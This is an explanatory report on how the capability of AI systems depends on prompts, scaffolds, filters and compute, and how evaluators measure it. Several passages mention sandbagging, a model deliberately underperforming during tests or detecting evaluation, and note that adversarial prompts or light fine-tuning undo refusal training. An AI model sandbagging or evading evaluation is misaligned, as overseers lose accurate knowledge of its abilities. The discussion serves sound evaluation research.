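# Latent and effective capability of AI systems

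## Three things "capability" can mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do, and how well, under given conditions. Most current AI products are built on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply. The same model can fail a task in one product and complete it in another that supplies better instructions, more tools or more computing time. Effective capability is the performance that a product's users get. Latent capability is the best performance that anyone could get from the model with stated methods and a stated budget. Measured capability is the performance that evaluators find when they test a model for useful or dangerous abilities, and it may be close to either of the others or to neither.

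### The parts of an AI system

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by showing it worked examples or by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones. Post-training turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and trains it to refuse harmful requests. The weights usually stay fixed after release.

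Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that such a model, on its own, takes text in, gives text out and stops, with no memory from one call to the next. The software around the model supplies everything else. The product's developer writes a system prompt, which puts standing instructions before the user's text. Tools such as a web search or a code interpreter let the system act. The model can only write a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software then runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

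That software is called the scaffold, or harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines the harness as everything around the model, including the rule for trimming conversations that grow too long. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, but acknowledges that many products ignore the difference. This report uses the words as synonyms because the distinction doesn't affect anything below.

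Safeguards, test-time compute and the user also affect the result. Safeguards include refusals trained into the weights during post-training and separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a task when someone runs it. It is usually counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and more of it allows longer reasoning or more attempts. The user words the request, may or may not notice mistakes, and decides whether to try again.

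### Where the model ends

A model consists of its weights and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system adds other components to the model. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

The boundary between model and system is less clear than this suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of "AI model" were scarce and often circular. It proposes defining the model as the components that consist of trained parameters. This excludes the system prompt, any database the system searches for facts, and the temperature setting that controls how random the output is. It includes a small trained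 adapter attached to frozen weights. Filters are harder to classify because some are themselves trained networks.

Companies have not used the words consistently either. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, and that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. The title of such a document is therefore a poor guide to what was tested. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that leaderboards listed two different results as "GPT-5.5". GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with tools and several lines of reasoning run in parallel, scored 57.2%.

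Courts have had to distinguish between a system and its underlying model too. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added had elicited the output.

### Latent, measured and effective capability

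The *International AI Safety Report* defines capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The notation below, which was devised here and is not standard in the field, requires those conditions to be stated. The closest published notation is in *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks and defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of model and harness. That harness consists of three procedures: one selects the text that goes to the model, one carries out the model's actions and one decides when to stop.

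For a fixed set of tasks, let P(w, e, b) be the success rate of a model with weights w under elicitation e with budget b.

- The weights w are those the developer released.
- The elicitation e is everything that people do after training to get performance out of the weights: prompts, tools, scaffold, the number of attempts and the skill of the person typing. Safeguards belong here as well, because a blocked answer is a failed task. So does further training, where the stated methods allow it.
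- The budget b is the test-time compute available per task.

P is a rate over many runs, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore recommends running each task several times.

Now write e₁ and b₁ for the setup in a deployed product, and e₂ and b₂ for the setup in an evaluator's test. Then:

- Effective capability = P(w, e₁, b₁).
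- Measured capability = the evaluator's estimate of P(w, e₂, b₂).
- Latent capability = the maximum of P(w, e, b) over every e in a stated set of methods E and every b up to a stated limit B.

Latent capability is undefined until someone specifies E and B. If E had no limits, it would include a scaffold with the answers written into it, and every model would score 100%. Milder versions of this happen in practice. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, separates what a small 1.2-billion-parameter model contributed to a search for a planted target from what its scaffold contributed. The scaffold accounted for nearly all of the recall, the share of what was there that the system found.

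Latent capability is a maximum over the setups within E and B, so if the deployed setup is one of them, effective capability cannot exceed latent capability. The same limit applies to the true success rate in the evaluator's setup, though a score from a handful of runs can land above the true rate by luck. The measured score can be higher or lower than the effective one. An evaluator who removes the filters, writes expert prompts and allows forty times the tokens will probably get a higher score than the product. An evaluator with a crude setup may get a lower one, which is under-elicitation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites another study in which, with the model held fixed, one harness scored 19.1% when the testers connected it to the benchmark through a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

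Evaluators cannot try every method in a large E, so their results give only a lower bound on latent capability. A high score shows that the system has the ability, but a low score shows only that one setup did not bring it out. A low score is stronger evidence that the ability is absent when the evaluator has tried harder to elicit it.

Evaluators also differ in which quantity they want to measure. The British AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, aims to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, using techniques such as prompts that break a task into steps, external tools, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other. Singapore AISI, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), tells testers to access a system the way its users do and to reproduce its real tools, guardrails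 and filters. Both approaches are sensible, but the first estimates latent capability and the second effective capability, and readers can't tell from the score alone which was measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore calls for evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success.

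### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company releases a model inside a plain chatbot, and three parties run the same weights on the same 100 software tasks. The numbers in this example are invented, and each score is an average over many runs.

| Setup | What surrounds the weights | Budget per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot, at release | Short system prompt, filters, no tools | 5,000 tokens | 30 |
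| Evaluator's test, at release | Command line, simple loop, no filters | 200,000 tokens | 50 |
| Better scaffold, one year later | Command line, memory, automatic checking of each step | 200,000 tokens | 70 |

At release, the effective capability is 30 and the measured capability is 50. For the latent capability, let E be all the methods known at release and B be 200,000 tokens, and suppose the best combination of those methods would have solved 55 tasks. The latent capability is then 55, and the evaluator did a decent job, falling five tasks short of it.

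A year later, somebody builds the better scaffold. If E now includes it, the latent capability is at least 70, even though the weights and the budget are the same. The earlier figure of 55 is still correct for the earlier E, but it would be wrong to quote it as a permanent ceiling on what those weights can do.

Next, the company adds the new scaffold to its product, along with a filter that blocks eight tasks the system would otherwise have solved. Effective capability is now 62. The evaluator's old measured score of 50 used to overstate the product's capability and now understates it. Effective capability is also above the old latent figure of 55, which does not break the ordering because the product now uses a method outside the old E.

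Using more input tokens does not guarantee a better result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that on one public benchmark of command-line tasks, changing the harness raised a single model's score from 52.1% to 57.8%, even though the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. The definition therefore takes the maximum score over all budgets up to B, not just the score at B. A gap of under six points may also be partly due to chance, and the paper criticizes earlier comparisons for not checking whether changing the harness moves a score more than a plain rerun does.

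### Why claims of danger need the distinction

The claim that an AI is dangerous because it can break into computer networks could be about the product, in which case its filters and the skill of ordinary customers matter. It could also be about the weights in the hands of a well-funded group that has stolen or downloaded them, in which case the product's filters don't matter. A new filter lowers effective capability but leaves latent capability unchanged, so "this is safe" can be true of the product and false of the weights. The opposite mistake is to attribute an alarming score to the model when much of it may come from an elaborate scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites work in which pass rates varied roughly fourfold when only the harness around a frontier model changed, and it argues that a single score for model and scaffold together should not be read as a measurement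 of the model. The right E and B depend on which actors one is worried about. The AI Security Institute observes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power.

### Capability and propensity

Capability, or what a system can do, is different from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Even an accurate measure of latent capability is therefore not enough to predict how a system will behave when nobody is trying to elicit that capability. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but hardly ever write one.

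*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. The usual model of capability, taken from the theory of human testing, sets the chance of success at σ(a(θ − d)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a is the sharpness of the transition. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, where e is the mathematical constant, not elicitation. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability. With a propensity, both too little and too much can reduce the chance of success. Each task therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), which peaks midway between the limits. As u goes to infinity, this becomes the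 ordinary capability curve.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A system that is too risk-averse takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to calculate the averages. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone. The questions were deliberately easy so that lack of ability would not affect the results, and four tendencies are a small sample. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method to other traits.

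The importance of a model's propensities depends on the kind of danger. When a criminal uses a chatbot to do harm, the criminal supplies the intention, and the model's propensities matter mainly because the criminal may have to get around its refusals. Propensities matter as much as skill when the concern is an autonomous system doing harm that nobody asked for.

The two are hard to separate in testing. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, whatever its ability. Evaluators deal with refusals by testing a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test, is harder to correct for, and the *Singapore Consensus* calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A low score is evidence of inability only if the model was in some sense trying.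 *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account that includes this condition in the definition of capability.

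## What it takes for a model to be able to do something

Refusals can hide a model's ability, and a model can also answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a definition meant to handle both cases: a model is able to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities. It adapts an old theory of human abilities and inherits some of that theory's problems.

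### Abilities in people

According to the simple conditional analysis, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. David Hume suggested the idea in 1748 and G. E. Moore gave it a modern form in 1912. It explains how people can have abilities they aren't using. For example, someone sitting down is able to stand because she would stand if she tried.

Philosophers also separate general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. At the service line, with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from doing so. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, treats the difference as one of degree, depending on how much of the person's actual situation we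 hold fixed.

Effective capability is close to a specific ability, since it is what the system can do with the prompt, tools and filters it actually has. Latent capability is more like a general ability, except that a general ability normally holds across many situations, while latent capability is performance in the single best setup. If a model solves a problem only with one elaborate prompt, its latent capability on that problem is high, but philosophers would call its ability "local", meaning that the model can use it only in a narrow range of circumstances.

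### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners assume that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. Background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each token, and any filters or other software around the network. This definition is close to that of latent capability. Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed by coincidence. For example, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

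Real tests have had the same problem. In 2019 researchers found that much of the success of BERT, an early language model, on tests of logical inference came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Researchers later found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset used to test causal reasoning.

The conditional analysis therefore adds a clause. A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the test questions: if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at doing X, then the output succeeds at X. Harding and Sharadin call this "trying" for convenience, and nothing in the account requires a model to have intentions. They offer a behavioural test with two parts:

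- The output changes when the tester makes a change that matters to X.
- The output stays the same when the tester makes a change that doesn't matter to X.

A model that can add should change its answer when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model following an instruction to say 57 fails the first condition. A model following an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to pick 57.

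To evaluate a model this way, a tester runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, attempts 40 and gets 36 right. Its ordinary success rate P(w, e, b) is 36%, but its success rate when trying is 90%. Testing a helpful-only version of the model might show whether it also gets 90% of the other 60 questions right. The rate could be lower on those questions, because the model may have attempted only the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

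The behavioural test can also misclassify a model that is sandbagging. A model that deliberately made every sum one too high would pass both parts, since its answers would change with the numbers and not with the wording. It would be recorded as trying to add and failing. The definition still handles this case correctly, because "adding and then giving a wrong answer" explains the outputs better than "adding" does. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way of applying their definition, and they expect some cases to require looking at the computations inside the model.

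### How reliable is reliable enough

Being able to do something requires some reliability. A program that picked every token at random could produce any correct answer by luck, but hardly anyone would say it was able to do mathematics. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold, because the right one depends on the capability. If the capability is producing hate speech, for example, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

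Jaster makes a similar point about people. A darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a hundred throws would not usually count as able to hit it, though in some contexts she might. On Jaster's "success view", a person has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act, where what counts as large enough depends on the context. This suits language models well, since evaluators already measure proportions. The success view can also rank a weather forecaster who is right in 99% of weather conditions above one who is right in 55%. The simple conditional analysis cannot distinguish them on a day when both would be right, because each would succeed if they tried.

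*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), an engineering paper, gives a related definition that does not mention trying. It defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. One failed item does not count as a capability failure, because the cause may be random variation, ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer. This definition is sensible for deciding what to train next, but it does not distinguish a model that refuses every question about viruses from one that does not know the answers, since both fail consistently. Telling them apart requires something like the "trying" clause.

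### Do the old objections apply to models?

The simple conditional analysis fell out of favour because of counterexamples. In one, a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would succeed if she tried, yet she surely has the ability. This is a minor problem for models, because an analysis that requires reliable success allows some misses.

A glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. The packaging masks the fragility, and a content filter masks a model's ability in the same way. Harding and Sharadin argue that even a perfect filter would leave the model's general ability intact and remove only its "deployment-specific" ability, the one it can exercise inside the filtered product. This follows from their definition, which requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions, because a tester can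 switch the filter off.

It is harder to say which obstacles a tester may remove. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, compares a model's "natural" capability on a task with its "intrinsic" capability, which is its performance when the tester supplies correct answers to the steps the task depends on. If a model gets a calculation wrong because it misread a chart, supplying the right figures may show that it can do the calculation, but it would be odd to conclude that it can answer questions about charts. Whether the misreading hides an ability or is part of an inability depends on which of these tasks is being tested.

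Jaster shows that, for abilities in general, the simple analysis is hard to fix by adding the condition that nothing interferes. Under the amended analysis, a person has an ability if she would succeed when she tried and nothing interfered. But "nothing interfered" is hard to define except as the absence of whatever would cause failure, and on that definition everyone is able to do everything.

Another objection concerns agents who cannot try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer describes a man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet because he has a pathological aversion to them. If he tried, he would succeed, so the simple analysis wrongly credits him with the ability. The closest parallel in language models is refusal training, in which developers commonly use human ratings of a model's answers to make harmful ones rarer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the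 model tries, not how well it does when it tries. They point out that adversarial prompts get around such training and that modest further fine-tuning easily undoes it.

Harding and Sharadin concede that their account would have a problem if training were so effective that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One possible repair comes from a theory of human abilities by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some suitable action be "practically available" to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory doesn't explain what makes an action available. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin suggest using the probability that the model produces text amounting to the action. That probability depends on the prompt,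 and nobody has said how low it must be before the ability is gone. In practice, the answer depends on what access the person asking has to the model. Someone who can only type prompts would find no ability in the perfectly trained model, while someone who has the weights might restore it in an afternoon.

Finally, Kittle (2023) objects in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that we ascribe abilities to things that cannot try. A particle detector is able to detect the Higgs boson, and warm air is able to hold more moisture than cold air. Harding and Sharadin largely avoid this objection by replacing trying with a claim about the best explanation of an output. But the tester then has to judge which changes to a question matter, which is difficult for some skills. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters.

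Some philosophers now analyse abilities as dispositions, like fragility, but switching to this theory may not help much. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that it shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

### Consequences for testing and comparing models

The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain why changing the prompt raises a score. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a few solved examples in the prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting the task. An evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell these effects apart.

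Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of abilities gives each model the conditions in which it does best, because identical conditions can handicap one model more than another. They are replying to HELM, an evaluation framework from 2022 that deliberately gave every model the same prompt. HELM's developers acknowledged that other prompts would give better results, but regarded prompts as part of user behaviour. The "trying" clause is supposed to stop evaluators from abusing the freedom to choose each model's conditions, since a model that copies an answer out of its prompt isn't trying to solve the problem.

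Testing models with identical prompts is a reasonable way to predict what happens when users switch models without changing their habits. Comparing latent capability requires prompts tailored to each model, with comparable effort put into each set. If a team spends a month on prompts for its own model and a day on prompts for a competitor's, the result partly reflects the difference in effort.

### The triviality problem

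Under both the conditional analysis and the definition of latent capability, a model has an ability if some suitable conditions bring it out. Without limits on those conditions, nearly every large network would count as having nearly every ability.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and proved that for every computable function, a finite prompt alone can make the network compute it. The prompt contains a program, which the network carries out step by step in its output. This network is theoretical and relies on exact arithmetic. But Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a system prompt with which a commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a rule system. This system can simulate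 any computer if its working text can grow without limit.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, obtained the same kind of result from untrained networks with random weights. They kept each network frozen and trained a separate encoder to translate symbols into inputs for the network and a decoder to translate its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which depended on the architecture, the random networks correctly executed all 1,857 rules of a similar system.

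Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, so that a suitable prompt is easier to find, but doesn't give the model its computational power. They also argue that language models' failures at planning or reasoning don't reveal inherent computational limits. Even if they are right, an evaluator who asks whether a model can plan a cyberattack is not asking whether a person who already had a planning algorithm could run it on the model.

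The "trying" clause doesn't solve this problem. It excludes a prompt that contains the answers, but not one that contains a complete multiplication program. With that program, the output changes with the numbers as it should, so it looks like a real attempt at multiplying, even though whoever wrote the prompt supplied the method.

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) describes a proof by Giannou and colleagues that adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network, can make a random network match any sufficiently smaller target network. Unrestricted fine-tuning could even replace all of a model's weights with those of a better model of the same design.

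The opposite policy, allowing no elicitation, is no better, because a badly worded prompt, a refusal or an answer in the wrong format would then count as proof that the model can't do the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour before fine-tuning.

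Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned network as a new model, so its successes do not directly count as successes of the original. But if very little fine-tuning produces an ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model had it. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much computation the fine-tuning requires.

Donoway and colleagues offer a measure in bits. Before each step of fine-tuning, they record how badly the current model predicts the next correct answer, expressed as the number of bits needed to correct it. They add up these costs over all n training examples and subtract what the finished model would need for n new examples:

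Excess description length = (total bits during training) − n × (average bits per new example after training)

The result estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, which takes one bit per answer, and reach 0.1 bits per answer after 1,000 examples. At that final rate, 1,000 answers would take 100 bits. If one model learns almost immediately and uses 150 bits in total, its excess is 50 bits. If the other learns slowly and uses 700, its excess is 600. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed twelve times as much information, which suggests that it had more to learn. The figure depends on the training algorithm, so anyone who states a limit in bits has to name the algorithm too.

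None of these measures has a natural boundary between elicitation and teaching, so evaluators have to choose and state a limit on methods and resources. A usable claim might be that a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with any prompt that two engineers can write in a week, fine-tuning on at most 1,000 examples, and 200,000 tokens per task. Where possible, reporting how success rises with elicitation effort would be more informative, since a single figure doesn't show whether the next ten percentage points would take a day or a year.

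### The statistical meaning of "latent"

Statisticians use "latent" differently, for a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that they infer from many measurements. Psychologists infer personality traits from questionnaires in this way. In a simple version, the score of model i on test j is

score = λⱼ × fᵢ + error

where fᵢ is the model's level of some underlying ability and λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The ability θ in the S-shaped curve from the theory of human testing is latent in the same sense.

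Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines whether such estimates have construct validity, meaning that they capture the abilities they are supposed to capture. Using results from a public leaderboard, Kearns finds that the standard method from the social sciences produces a dominant factor that appears to be mostly a stand-in for model size. A rival method from computer science, which predicts performance from trends in scale, ignores measurement error and fits the observed tests too closely. Kearns combines the two in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. This model fits the data more economically than the first method and predicts results on unfamiliar tests better than the second.

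This work addresses a weakness of benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate latent capability in the sense of the best performance that elicitation can produce. A statistical factor summarises the scores used to compute it. If every test used a crude prompt, the factor describes how models perform with crude prompts, and a model that refused half the questions will appear less able than it is.

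## Prompts, tools and scaffolds added after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys five types of improvement to a trained model: prompting, tools, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Prompting and scaffolding don't change the model's weights, while tools and solution choice sometimes need a little fine-tuning. Data improvements fine-tune the model on better examples, so they can also teach it to do things it could not do before.

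### Prompts

A prompting method changes only the input text. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the real question. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, came in several sizes. On a set of language tests called SuperGLUE, the version with 6.7 billion parameters (roughly, weights) did better with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. On two other tests, the examples helped about as much as doubling the model's size. The smallest versions gained little on any of these tests.

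Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, so that each step can build on the last. This can make the reply ten times as long. On two sets of math word problems, it improved a 62-billion-parameter Google model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did.

Developers have since trained reasoning models to work step by step without being asked, which leaves less for a prompt to add. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models on 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and rerunning the same setup produced about as much variation. Prompts still matter a good deal when the model works as an agent, because they also have to explain the tools and the rules of the task.

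### Tools

A tool supplies something that a model's weights lack, such as exact arithmetic or today's news. Toolformer, a 2023 system in Davidson and colleagues' survey, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Toolformer then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. But the translator didn't noticeably improve its translations, and smaller versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

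Adding tools can also make an agent perform worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. This is one company's experience with one agent, but it's plausible because every extra tool takes up room in the prompt and gives the model another chance to choose the wrong one.

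### Scaffolds

The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is the basic loop of tool calls and results. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, also describes a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

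Other scaffolds try to keep the conversation short enough for the model to handle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. Arcgentica, an early scaffold for the benchmark, has an orchestrator that never plays the games. It gives tasks to other copies of the model and receives only short summaries of what they found.

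The same games offer some of the best evidence on which parts of a scaffold help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a scaffold in which the model writes down its theory of a game as a computer program. The scaffold then does three things:

- It replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions.
- It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal.
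- It carries out the moves one at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Claude Opus 4.8 played the ten hardest public games with each part removed in turn. The score combines levels completed and actions used, compared with people playing for the first time.

| Version of the scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory in ordinary prose, not a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
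| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stopping at failed predictions | 52.4% |

Stopping when a prediction failed mattered most. In one game without this feature, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

A scaffold's structure can also hurt performance. When METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model in one run made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR's tester suspected that the model focused too much on completing the items on a list, and Claude Code's prompts encourage to-do lists.

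### Choosing among several answers

A model can also answer the same question many times, then submit the most common answer (majority voting) or the one that scores highest (best-of-n). In a 2021 experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 as a "verifier", which rated 100 candidate solutions to each math word problem. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, though it used about 200 times as much computation per answer as the smaller model would have used without the verifier.

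Selecting among candidate answers doesn't help when none of them is right, or when the verifier can't identify the right one. Voting can also fail because a model's most common answer may be wrong.

Repairing answers can get past the first of these limits. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested three models on problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Picking the best of 32 answers gave accuracies of 21.4% for Grok 4, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.1% for GPT-5. Each model solved five of the six problems when a pipeline checked its solutions for errors and had it revise them. Six problems are a very small test, and some of the gain may come from extra computation, but Grok 4's weights were clearly capable of scoring much higher than 21.4%.

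### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a factual quiz may not be equally large improvements. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into compute-equivalent gain:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score, p.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
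4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

On a graph of scores against training compute, this is the horizontal distance from the enhanced model to the curve for ordinary models.

Two published results are sometimes enough to give a lower bound on the gain from a prompting method, measured as the equivalent increase in training compute. Every version of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to model size. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter version with examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. The larger version used about 26 times as much training compute, so the examples improved the smaller version's performance by more than a 26-fold increase in compute would have.

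Otherwise, one has to estimate the curve. In a 2023 experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a verifier to check each step of a mathematical solution and not just the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model pre-trained with about 200 times more compute had scored 72% instead of 52%. Suppose that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Then 20 points correspond to a factor of 200, and 8 points correspond to

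200^(8/20) ≈ 8.3.

The better verifier therefore improved performance about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute. Training it took about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, but that figure excludes the work of the people who labelled 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds a step.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the survey, gives the main result as gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute, at less than 1% of the training cost. That figure covers only the one-off cost of fine-tuning, and several of the methods also made the model about 100 times more expensive to run.

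These numbers are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own methods. The gain also varies widely by task. Toolformer's gain was above 20 on arithmetic but about 1, meaning no improvement, on translation.

A huge compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra training does little for that test. Google's Minerva combined fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text with majority voting. A straight-line fit gives Minerva a gain of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,200,000 on another. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

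The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The original estimate was about 9, but it was based on models trained on too little text for their size, which made the larger ones look worse than they should have. With better-trained models and tests that involved less math, the estimate fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless.

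The measure is undefined for many agents. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code however long it trains, so no C′ exists. This is a serious limitation because much of the current interest is in agents.

It is also unclear how gains from different methods combine. Two methods that each give a 10-fold gain would together give a 100-fold gain if their gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower, but they had too little data to check. For example, the gains from voting and a verifier are unlikely to multiply, since both weed out the same wrong answers.

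### How much can modest effort add?

A developer has usually done a lot of post-training before outsiders see a model. In 2024 METR tried to measure how much more improvement was possible. It assembled 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming, fixing servers and looking up information, and gave several versions of GPT-4 up to 500,000 tokens per task.

In a basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded 30% of the time. OpenAI's post-training thus made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick one. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

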